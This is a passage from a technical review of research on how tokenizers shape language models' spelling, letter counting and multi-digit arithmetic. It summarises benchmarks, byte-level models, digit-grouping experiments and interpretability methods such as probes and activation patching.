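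The same unfamiliarity hurt Llama on tasks that don't involve spelling. Across 20 benchmarks, it kept on average 79.4% of its score with canonical tokens when it received character-level tokens instead. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8%, and OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 62.0%. All three are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further on example requests and responses. Models without that training did much worse and often answered in misspelled nonsense.

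As a rough approximation, then,

change in accuracy = benefit of separate letters − cost of unfamiliar tokens.

If the harm is never negative, the benefit is at least as large as the measured gain, which for counting would be at least seven points. A loss is much harder to interpret. The fall on CUTE shows that the harm was larger than the benefit, but the benefit could still be substantial.

Comparing CUTE with the other short-answer benchmarks gives some idea of how much separate letters help. Llama kept 77.5% of its CUTE score, against a short-answer average of 82.7%, and Qwen kept 87.4% against 92.7%, so there is no evidence that separate letters helped either model. OLMo kept 89.7% of its CUTE score but only 65.4% on average, so separate letters may have offset much of the loss for OLMo.

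The gain on code is harder to explain, because the task doesn't obviously depend on single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that character-level tokens give the model more direct access to the written form. The gain can't be a general effect on multiple-choice questions, since Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by 24 points under the same treatment. The code result comes from 4,800 questions in six programming languages, but only one model.

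Two changes to the design would help separate the benefit of splitting words into letters from the harm of unfamiliar tokens. One is to add a condition with random non-canonical tokens, which are also unfamiliar but leave many letters inside longer tokens. If the model did better with character-level tokens than with random ones, the separate letters would be the likely reason. Zheng and colleagues include this condition for the 20 benchmarks but don't report it for letter counting. The other change is to split only the word being tested and leave the instructions in canonical tokens, so that less of the prompt is unfamiliar.

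### The cost in other languages

Unfamiliar tokens usually lower a model's scores more in other languages than in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, July 2026) covers 27 languages and six tasks in mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The table gives the average drop in score as a share of the score with canonical tokenization.

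| Model | Random non-canonical tokens | Character-level tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Non-canonical sequences are usually longer than canonical ones, and the extra length could have caused the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this on a set of science questions by using only sequences within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the token boundaries matters apart from length. English was among the more stable languages, while Basque and Dutch had some of the larger declines.

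None of the six tasks tests spelling, so these figures mainly estimate the loss in the approximation above. An evaluator who repeats the letter-counting experiment in Basque and finds no improvement therefore learns very little, because a large loss could hide a real benefit. The problem may shrink as models improve. On one question-answering task, the loss with random tokens was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

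Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3-8B further on English questions in many different tokenizations. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.2% with character-level tokens and from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens, so the relative loss barely changed, from 16.0% to 15.5%. Ghosh and Jyothi describe the training as an effective remedy, but it improved the model's general accuracy on the questions more than its ability to handle character-level tokens.

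### Models trained with different tokenizers

Training each model with its own tokenizer from the start avoids the problem of unfamiliar tokens. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues did this for *TokSuite* (2026), a set of 14 models with about one billion parameters each. The models share an architecture, a mix of training text and, as far as possible, starting weights. Their tokenizers come from existing models and range from GPT-2's to ByT5's, which turns every byte into a token.

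The test starts with easy questions, such as the capital of France, which most of the models answer correctly. It then alters the text with typos, missing accents, unusual Unicode characters and other changes that users might make. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on the original text − accuracy on the altered text) / accuracy on the original text.

The average drop ranged from 17% with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 27% with Tekken. ByT5's tokenizer had an average drop of 22%, the same as three tokenizers that use longer tokens. Its drop on English spelling and grammar mistakes was 4%, compared with an average of 11%, but on English typos and similar noise it did no better than GPT-2's tokenizer, at 14%. Byte-level input therefore helps with some kinds of altered text but not others.

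Model size had only a small effect on the drop. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, it was 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at one billion and 22% at seven billion.

Since nearly everything else was equal, the choice of tokenizer must have caused at least part of these differences. It is less clear which feature of the tokenizer matters, because the 14 differ in vocabulary size, splitting rules and how they clean up text before splitting it. The cleanup can have a large effect. Letters in decorative Unicode styles caused an average drop of 53%, but only 11% with the XGLM tokenizer, which first converts them to ordinary letters. TokenMonster had the lead, but it was also less accurate on the original questions.

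Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text also differed between models. It was about 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness. TokSuite has no letter-counting task, so it can't test whether the tokenizer causes models to miscount the r's in "strawberry".

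Cosma and colleagues isolated two features of the tokenizer in much smaller models, with about 10 million parameters. They varied the vocabulary from 256 to 32,768 tokens and the length of the multi-character tokens from four to eight characters, and kept everything else fixed. Larger vocabularies and longer tokens both delayed the point at which a model suddenly learned to edit characters. The delay grew roughly in proportion to

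√(V × k),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and k is the number of characters per token. Going from 256 to 32,768 tokens makes V 128 times larger, so by this rule a model would need about 11 times as many training steps.

They then added a small component that lets the model look up the characters in each token. Models with this component learned the character tasks early, whatever the vocabulary size. The tokens stayed the same, so the delay must have come from the lack of direct access to the characters. On Wikipedia text with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the models without the component never learned the tasks during the experiment. None of the tasks involves counting how often a letter occurs, and models this small may learn differently from large ones.

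### Teaching spelling without replacing the tokenizer

Rabe and colleagues similarly compared two models that differed only in whether their embeddings contained each token's spelling, so the added spelling must have caused the 15-point gain in letter counting. Accuracy in identifying the letter at a given position rose less, from 10.3% to 16.2%. Both models scored zero on the reversal task, writing the words forwards, so reversal evidently takes a procedure that neither had learned.

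Sims, Foster and colleagues' *StochasTok* (2025) changes the training instead of the embeddings. It randomly splits some tokens into pairs of smaller ones from the same vocabulary, so that "example" sometimes becomes "exam" and "ple". The usual setting attempts 100 splits in a text of 1,000 tokens. Training on several forms of the same word encourages the model to learn how the forms relate.

They trained a model with 50 million parameters in this way and another with the usual fixed tokens. They then trained both further, in the same way, on multiple-choice questions about words, such as which of four words has the most n's. The first model quickly reached almost perfect accuracy, and the second did not. The method also worked on GPT-2 when applied after its original training. Another 7,000 training steps with random splits let it learn the questions much better, while the same number of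 steps with ordinary tokens had no effect.

Both models received ordinary canonical tokens during the word questions, so the successful model had no more direct access to the letters than the unsuccessful one. It had learned more about what its tokens contain. This fits Boman's proof that tokenization preserves the information, and it suggests that the main damage happens in training, where a fixed tokenizer gives the model few chances to learn spelling. However, choosing the word with the most n's is easier than giving an exact count, and Sims and colleagues tested only small models.

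### Byte-level models

A byte-level model reads text as bytes rather than multi-character tokens. For English, this amounts to reading letters. In October 2026, *Byte Language Models* compared five such models with five that use subword tokens, which can be parts of words. All ten had further training on text tasks before being tested on CUTE. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each group.

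| CUTE task | Subword models | Byte-level models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 67.2–78.6% | 99.2–100% |
| Insert a letter | 17.3–31.5% | 99.2–99.8% |
| Delete a letter | 24.1–41.1% | 99.2–100% |
| Swap two letters | 3.2–18.0% | 99.5–100% |
| Substitute a letter | 17.2–32.0% | 99.5–100% |

For these tasks, the gap closes almost completely. Models trained on bytes throughout edit letters almost perfectly, whereas Llama, which learned from longer tokens, scored lower on the same benchmark when it was given character-level tokens. This strongly supports the objection that unfamiliar input distorts experiments like that of Zheng and colleagues.

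Switching to bytes doesn't guarantee such results, however. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte-level model converted from Olmo 3, a subword model, with a short period of extra training. About 0.04% of the data for that training was CUTE-style exercises that used none of the test words. The original Olmo 3 scored 56.9 on CUTE. After the same extra training with its tokenizer unchanged, it scored 72.9, and the byte-level version scored 78.6. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without changing the tokenizer. Without the exercises, the byte-level models did not learn what CUTE tests during the short training.

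The model's design matters too. Many byte-level models save computation by grouping bytes into larger chunks and doing most of their processing on those chunks. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) compared such designs with a model that works on bytes in every layer. The fully byte-level model did best on CUTE, and layers that work on characters generally helped. On general benchmarks, neither the fully byte-level model nor a subword model was clearly better.

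Grouping bytes into chunks removes much of the extra computation. The Byte Latent Transformer did this in 2024, and *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) developed the approach further with a model called H-Net. H-Net learns where to place the chunk boundaries, and its chunks are about 4.5 to 5 bytes long, close to the length of ordinary tokens. Above one billion parameters, it matched a strong BPE model in general language ability. That result makes byte-level models more practical, but it doesn't show that they spell well, since a model that does most of its computation on chunks may again have trouble with single letters.

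### What caused the failures, task by task

Tokenization is a major cause of failures at editing letters. The byte-level models scored close to 100% where subword models mostly scored below 40%, and Cosma and colleagues showed that longer tokens and larger vocabularies make models learn the skill later. Training can still partly overcome the problem, since Olmo 3 gained 16 points with its old tokenizer.

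Tokenization contributes to letter-counting errors, but how much depends on the conditions. Separating the letters removed a fifth of Llama's errors, but it made little difference for GPT-4o mini on long strings until the model could also reason. CUTE has no counting task, so its near-perfect byte-level scores don't show how many counting errors would remain without a tokenizer. Giving a balanced letter-counting test to two matched models, one that reads bytes and one that reads tokens, would measure this.

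There is less evidence that the tokenizer causes failures at finding a letter's position. Adding spelling to the embeddings helped a little, but most answers stayed wrong. The CharBench correlation with token length also suggests that the tokenizer contributes, but too few experiments exist to say how much. The choice of tokenizer clearly matters for misspelled or oddly formatted text, although reading bytes is not always the best choice. Researchers would need to replicate Llama's large gain in describing code with other models before generalizing from it.

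All these results come from small or older models. If the provider of a newer closed model accepts only text, an outside evaluator can't supply a different tokenization of the same text and has to rely on putting separators between letters. If the model then counted letters better, that would show that the format matters, but not that the tokenizer is the reason.

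## Arithmetic and the grouping of digits

A tokenizer can hide digits inside longer tokens just as it hides letters. Numbers bring an extra difficulty because a digit's value depends on how many digits follow it. The 4 stands for four hundred in 437 but four thousand in 4370. To add two numbers, a model must work out which digits belong in the same column, and the tokenizer can make this easy or hard.

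### How tokenizers split numbers

GPT-2's tokenizer treated numbers like any other text, so its tokens depended on which strings of digits were common. nostalgebraist's blog post *bpe blues +* describes how it splits the numbers up to 9999. For example, 2500 is one token, but 3500 is split into 35 and 00, and 4500 into 4 and 500. Among three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and the rest are two. A model trained on such tokens has to learn addition for many different ways of splitting numbers of the same length.

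Later tokenizers split numbers by a fixed rule. Meta's Llama 1 and 2 made every digit a token. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left, with any shorter group at the end. Llama 3 does the same. Grouping from the right, as people do when they write commas, puts the shorter group at the front.

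| Rule | How 8492079913 comes out | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 8 4 9 2 0 7 9 9 1 3 | Llama 1 and 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 (mostly), Solar Open |
| Threes from the left | 849 207 991 3 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 |
| Threes from the right | 8 492 079 913 | Trinity Large |

Solar Open splits numbers into single digits because, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), this represents numbers consistently and improves arithmetic. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) say they grouped digits in threes from the right so that each token has a fixed place value. The entry for Qwen3 comes from *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which also found that Olmo 3 mainly uses groups of three.

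For closed models, outsiders can sometimes infer the grouping rule from the developer's token-counting service. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that each extra digit added one token for Gemini 2.5, which suggests that each digit is its own token. For Claude Opus 4.1, the count rose by one for every three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports the same pattern for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and interprets it as grouping digits in threes from the left.

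These counts show the size of the groups, but it remains unclear whether Claude's tokenizer forms them from the left or the right. A number with d digits takes d/3 tokens, rounded up, in both cases.

### One sum in two groupings

An addition from the test set of Zheng and colleagues shows why the direction matters:

8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395.

With groups from the right, each column of tokens adds in place, and at most a 1 carries over to the next column.

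| | Billions | Millions | Thousands | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| Second number | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
| Carry from the next column | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Answer | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

With groups from the left, the two inputs still line up with each other, but the answer doesn't line up with them.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
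| First number | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
| Second number | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| Sum of each column, after carrying | 1336 | 935 | 839 | 5 |
| Answer | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |

The answer has eleven digits, one more than the inputs. Its first token, 133, contains only the first three digits of the first sum, 1336. The next token starts with the remaining 6, followed by the 93 of 935. Every later token in the answer also combines digits from two columns of input tokens. If the answer had ten digits, grouping from the left would also line up its tokens with those of the inputs. The sum of two random ten-digit numbers has an eleventh digit about 60% of the time.

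### Moving the boundaries with commas

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, ran the first systematic test of this effect. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, after eight worked examples. OpenAI's interface accepted text but not token IDs, so they used commas to make the tokenizer group digits from the right. Because no token in the vocabulary combines digits with a comma, 8,302,080 has to split at the commas.

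| Model (March 2023 version) | Plain digits, threes from the left | Commas, threes from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on commas being a common way to write numbers. Singh and Strouse also tested whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation. They put separators at the left-hand boundaries, and in another test added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change closed the gap. These controls make the result stronger evidence about token boundaries than most experiments that put separators between letters.

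They then tested GPT-3.5 on 1,300 problems, sorted by the length of the answer. With plain digits, the model got 94% right when the answer was as long as one of the inputs, but only 8.25% when it was longer than both. In two-thirds of the first kind of problem, the inputs had different lengths, so their digit groups, formed from the left, didn't line up, but this did little harm. GPT-3.5 failed when the answer's groups didn't line up with those of either input.

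In almost all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which starts the second token of the answer like the 6 in the worked sum, was wrong. The model may have written 133 and gone on to the next pair of groups without the leftover digit. The 8.25% accuracy is also close to what it would get by guessing one digit at random. The number of carries made no clear difference.

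GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits itself, but it had to write the new groups down before it could use them. When worked examples led it to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less.

The gap shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models were at least as accurate with correctly placed commas as without them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. If its tokenizer already gives every digit its own token, commas can't improve the alignment.

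### Why Llama gained 34 points

Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right, without commas, raised its score from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Better alignment is one likely reason. Another is that when digits are grouped from the right, a token in a given position from the right has the same place value in every number. When they are grouped from the left, a first token of 849 represents 849 million in a nine-digit number but 8,490 million in a ten-digit number, so the model needs the number's length to determine the token's value.

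The new digit groups were also unlikely to do much harm by being unfamiliar. Llama's vocabulary already included every three-digit token, and its training data probably contained many numbers with commas.

Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* supports this explanation. Grouping digits from the right instead of the left raised Llama 3 8B's addition score from 69.9% to 79.1%. After a few examples, the model also wrote its answers in groups from the right, although it had been trained on groups from the left. With single digits, accuracy dropped quickly as numbers grew. The researchers found no significant change in subtraction, so addition may account for most of the gain that Zheng and colleagues measured. Even with the better grouping, Llama-3.1-8B got 29.8% of the problems in Zheng and colleagues' test wrong.

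### Training models on different number tokens

Singh and Strouse wrote that the ideal experiment would be to train the same model on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers. Hugging Face did something close to this with models of about 1.45 billion parameters. It tested them on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with and without decimals.

| Digits per number | Ordinary BPE | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
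|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Grouping digits from the right worked better than grouping them from the left, and single-digit tokens did best by a wide margin on numbers with three or more digits. But these models differ in computation as well as alignment. A five-digit answer takes five forward passes with single digits and two with groups of three, so the single-digit model does more computation in total and has a smaller task in each pass.

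In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tried to separate the effect of reading digits in groups from that of writing them in groups. They trained very small models to add three-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order. Models that wrote one digit at a time learned reliably, however they read the inputs, but models that had to write the whole answer as one token often failed to learn.

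The difference is less clear in the best runs. Models that read single digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%, and models that read whole numbers and wrote single digits reached 98.6%. Only models that both read and wrote whole numbers stayed well behind, at 85.3%. The way a model writes numbers therefore seems to have more effect on how reliably it learns than on the accuracy it can eventually reach.

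Benchmarks rarely account for how models split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues looked at 120 recent papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning and found that 11 mentioned it. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning it.

### Carries run from right to left

Single-digit tokens prevent misaligned groups but don't remove every cause of error. People add from the right, so they know each carry before they reach the next column, but a model writes the leftmost digit first. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the answer starts with 3 or 4 depending on whether the units carry. Here 7 + 5 = 12, so they do carry, and the answer is 402.

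In 2025, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models look only one digit ahead. Let t be the sum of the two digits in the next column to the right. Then

carry = 0 if t ≤ 8; carry = 1 if t ≥ 10; carry = a guess if t = 9.

They tested this rule on 100 additions of each of five kinds. The table gives the share of completely correct answers.

| Kind of addition | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
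|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 99% | 100% |
| Units carry, tens don't | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry, units don't | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 94% |
| Tens add up to 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 80% |

The errors occurred where the rule predicts them, but there were too few for the rule to be a strict limit. Guessing would give about 50% in the last two rows, so both models must have used some information about the units. The researchers calculated that the rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, assuming all 19 possible values of t are equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 occurs one time in ten, which lowers the figure to 95%. Gemma-2-9B reached 98.8%.

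The rule also explains why longer lists of numbers are harder to add. With two numbers, one column in ten is ambiguous. With four, three in ten are, because the carry can be anything from 0 to 3. The accuracy of the Mistral and Gemma models fell as the rule predicts, though it fell somewhat further than predicted for eight or more numbers.

Groups of three leave fewer places for this kind of error, since the model works out three digits at once. When Llama 3 added six-digit numbers, it tended to get the last digit of the first token wrong if the carry had started two columns further right. The version with 70 billion parameters did the same. With GPT-3.5, using commas to fix the alignment removed most errors, but 24 of the 25 that remained were off by one in the last digit of a token, which fits the same pattern of carry errors.

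A long chain of carries isn't always hard, however. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models got at least 96.8% right when a carry ran through every digit. They scored only 65.6% to 73.8% on problems that looked as if they would produce a long chain but didn't. A test of carries should include both kinds of problem.

### How models add internally

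To find where a model computes the carry, Baeumel and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma-2-9B while it worked on sums such as 347 + 231. They gave the neurons associated with the tens digit the values from a sum whose tens do carry, such as 347 + 482. On average, the probability of the original first digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points and the probability of the next digit up rose by 48.8, so these neurons evidently pass on the carry.

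*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes findings by Kantamneni and Tegmark, among others, that models represent whole numbers as points on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/T, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. With T = 10, adding 7 and 5 gives the angle for 2, the last digit of 12. Circles with other periods supply the rest of the information. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August.

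*All for One* (2025) cites evidence that models add using a collection of heuristics, each of which works for a limited range of inputs, rather than a single procedure. The tokenizer also affects what they learn. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model trained on six-digit additions developed patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 when its tokens held three digits, but none when most of the numbers were single tokens.

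*Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026) shows that small models can represent a much better addition procedure than the one they normally learn. An AI agent wrote such a procedure directly into the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, whose tokenizer makes each digit a separate token. All ten versions correctly answered 3,000 test problems with numbers of up to 30 digits, while the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model became less accurate as the numbers grew.

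The ten versions could still fail when five to eight neighbouring columns each added up to 9. The test missed this flaw because random additions almost never contain so many of these columns in a row. A perfect score on random additions therefore doesn't prove that a model can add any two numbers.

### Long sums in 2026

Bie and colleagues, at Google, gave six models 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. All six, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code.

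Many of the wrong answers came from shifting one number sideways before adding. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 usually shifted it by three digits, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which in each case is the length of one full token. The models with single-digit tokens made more of these errors. Single-digit tokens avoid uneven groups but give the model more tokens to align.

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits in the inputs was a multiple of three. The misalignment in the worked sum can't explain this, because an answer with one more digit than the inputs is misaligned with them at any length. The short token at the end of inputs of other lengths is a more likely cause.

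Carry errors mostly occurred in columns that added up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability p, its chance of getting n of them right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of columns are of this kind, so a 100-digit addition has around 20 of them. With a 1% error rate on each of them, the model would get all 20 right 82% of the time.

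Newer models with reasoning do much better. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested several through their APIs on 31 October 2026, with reasoning at a high setting and a limit of 32,768 output tokens. Each cell in the table shows how many of 20 problems a model got right.

| Model | Add 100 digits | Add 300 digits | Add 1,000 digits | Multiply 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
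| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The three strongest models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits or on any of the products. Each cell has 20 problems, so small differences in score mean little. Many of the lower scores reflect the output limit. At 1,000 digits, Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens on 8 of its 11 failures, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 17 of 18. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their few errors were complete answers that looked like the correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

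Models use many more tokens on arithmetic when they reason. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 used an average of 3,779 tokens per addition at its highest reasoning setting and 21 at its lowest. Mohsenvand ran the newest models only with reasoning on, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement over 2025 comes from better addition in a single forward pass and how much from writing out more steps.

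## Character knowledge that a model holds but does not express

A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may lack the spelling of the word, or it may have the spelling, or even the count, in its internal activations and fail to use it. The two cases look the same from outside, but evaluators need to tell them apart because a better prompt or a little training is more likely to help in the second. Researchers sometimes call such unused information "hidden", but the term does not imply intent, unlike "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

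### Three ways to look inside a model

A model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a part called the MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

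A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property out of hidden states. For letter counts it can be as simple as

z = Wh,

where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights learned from labelled examples, and z has one score for each possible count. The probe's answer is the count with the highest score. If it works on new words, the hidden states contain information about the count, but the model may not use that information.

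The probe may not have found a count that the model computed. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), every token that the researchers varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, including an irrelevant number and a colour word, so a probe could compute an answer from traces of the question. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), classifiers perfectly recovered a number's remainder after division by 8 even from an untrained network. The numbers were in base 8, where this remainder is the last digit.

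A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a standard probe recovered a digit copied from the question only 12–27% of the time, but a probe that compared prompts differing only in that digit averaged 79–88% in three models. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which some inserted activations steered a model's output even though a probe and two other methods failed to read the answer from them.

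The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. Researchers multiply an intermediate hidden state by the model's own output matrix to see which answer the model would give if that layer were the last. This misses information that isn't yet in a form the output matrix can decode. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B added numbers, probes recovered the sums and carries from about layer 24, while the logit lens found little before layer 30.

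Activation patching tests what causes the output. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", and on a corrupted one that has "ada" in place of "apple". They then copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and see how far the output moves towards the clean answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta and colleagues measure this as

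share restored = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted),

where D is the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average logit of its main rivals. If D is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching, the patch has restored half the difference. A negative share means that the copied activation pushes the model away from the correct answer. The result applies to the chosen pair of prompts, and patching one part at a time can miss effects that depend on several parts together.

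### Spelling in token embeddings

Early probing work looked at token embeddings before the first layer processes them. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) trained a probe to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. The probe correctly spelled 32.9% of unseen tokens for a medium-sized GPT-2 and none when given random vectors. Some of this accuracy came from related words, since a probe trained on "dog" can easily spell "dogs". Accuracy fell to 17.9% when the tokens most similar to the test tokens were removed from the probe's training data.

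In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) used a probe to test only whether a token contains a given letter. They reported a score of 93.7 out of 100 for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, against 48.4 with random embeddings. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) argue that the 93.7 applies only to the letter z. They also note that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can score well by detecting length. With token lengths matched, they measured 84.0% for GPT-J, against 50% for guessing.

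Models can pick up some spelling from ordinary text because spelling correlates with grammar and meaning. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 85% of English adverbs contain a y, compared with 12% of all words. To test such explanations, Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text. Probe accuracy was 66.7% with normal text and 53.8% when they gave every token a random new spelling, which broke the link between spelling and meaning. With completely random letters, accuracy was still 58.2% for a BPE tokenizer, but 50% when each whole word was a token. The merge rules affect which tokens follow each other, and this alone gives a model some information about their letters.

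Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied how four models with about seven billion parameters spell, layer by layer. They gave the models a few spelled-out examples and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% correctly, and Amber, the weakest, 58.9%. Probes on the embeddings recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, but did worse on each later letter. Probes on the upper layers recovered every tested position almost perfectly. Accuracy rose sharply at what the paper calls a breakthrough layer, a little less than halfway through Llama 3 8B.

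Most of the spelling after the first letter therefore seems to become available during the forward pass. But the model had already received t and o when the probe was tested on the third letter of "token", and those letters make k easier to predict. The last layers also contain whatever letter the model is about to write. The experiment shows where the next letter becomes readable, which may not be where the model stores the spelling.

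Acharya, Rimal and colleagues found more character information in the embeddings than Hiraoka and Inui did. In *Character Information in Language Models*, they probed 16 models for a word's first, last and most frequent letter. They compared the probes with predictors that used only simple properties of the word, such as its length. About 70% of the probes' advantage over those predictors was already present in the embeddings. Part of the difference between the two results may come from words with several tokens. The test words were new to the probes but their tokens might not be, so a probe could learn that a word whose last token is "ing" ends in g.

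### Letter counts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta et al., April 2026) tested six base models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned version of each. The 10,000 questions were split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. A typical prompt for the base models was "The number of p's in apple is", and the most probable next token counted as the answer. The base models scored close to the 33% chance level, and the instruction-tuned ones scored about 40%.

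Linear probes did much better. The table gives their approximate accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over the letters of the alphabet.

| Hidden state | Count that the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | Letter's count in that token | above 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | Letter's count in the whole word | above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Letter's count in the whole word | below 80% |

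For the other models, probe accuracy at the end of the word was also above 80% in most layers. Datta and colleagues report that the probes could recover the correct count even when the model's answer was wrong. The model forms its answer at the last token of the prompt, so the lower accuracy there suggests that some information is lost before it reaches that token.

They then used the logit lens on about 100 questions that each model had answered wrongly, measuring the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the final layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, the final MLP by 8 and the MLP one layer earlier by 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened it by about 7.5 points, which was nearly all of the effect.

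Activation patching revealed no attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) that specialised in carrying letter information to the answer. Small effects, mostly below 5%, were scattered over many layers, though one head in Qwen's last layer had a negative effect of 10–15%. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the correct count and that a few late components then suppress it.

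### Do models suppress the correct count?

The logit-lens result is weaker evidence for suppression than it appears. Suppose the correct answer is 2, and before the final layer the model gives 1 and 2 a probability of 10% each. If the final layer raises these to 60% and 20%, the gap between the wrong and correct answers grows from 0 to 40 percentage points, even though the correct answer has become twice as likely. Datta and colleagues also chose questions that the models got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end.

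The study's activation patching used prompts on which the model already favoured the correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about its mistakes. The study also didn't disable the late components to see whether the correct answers came back.

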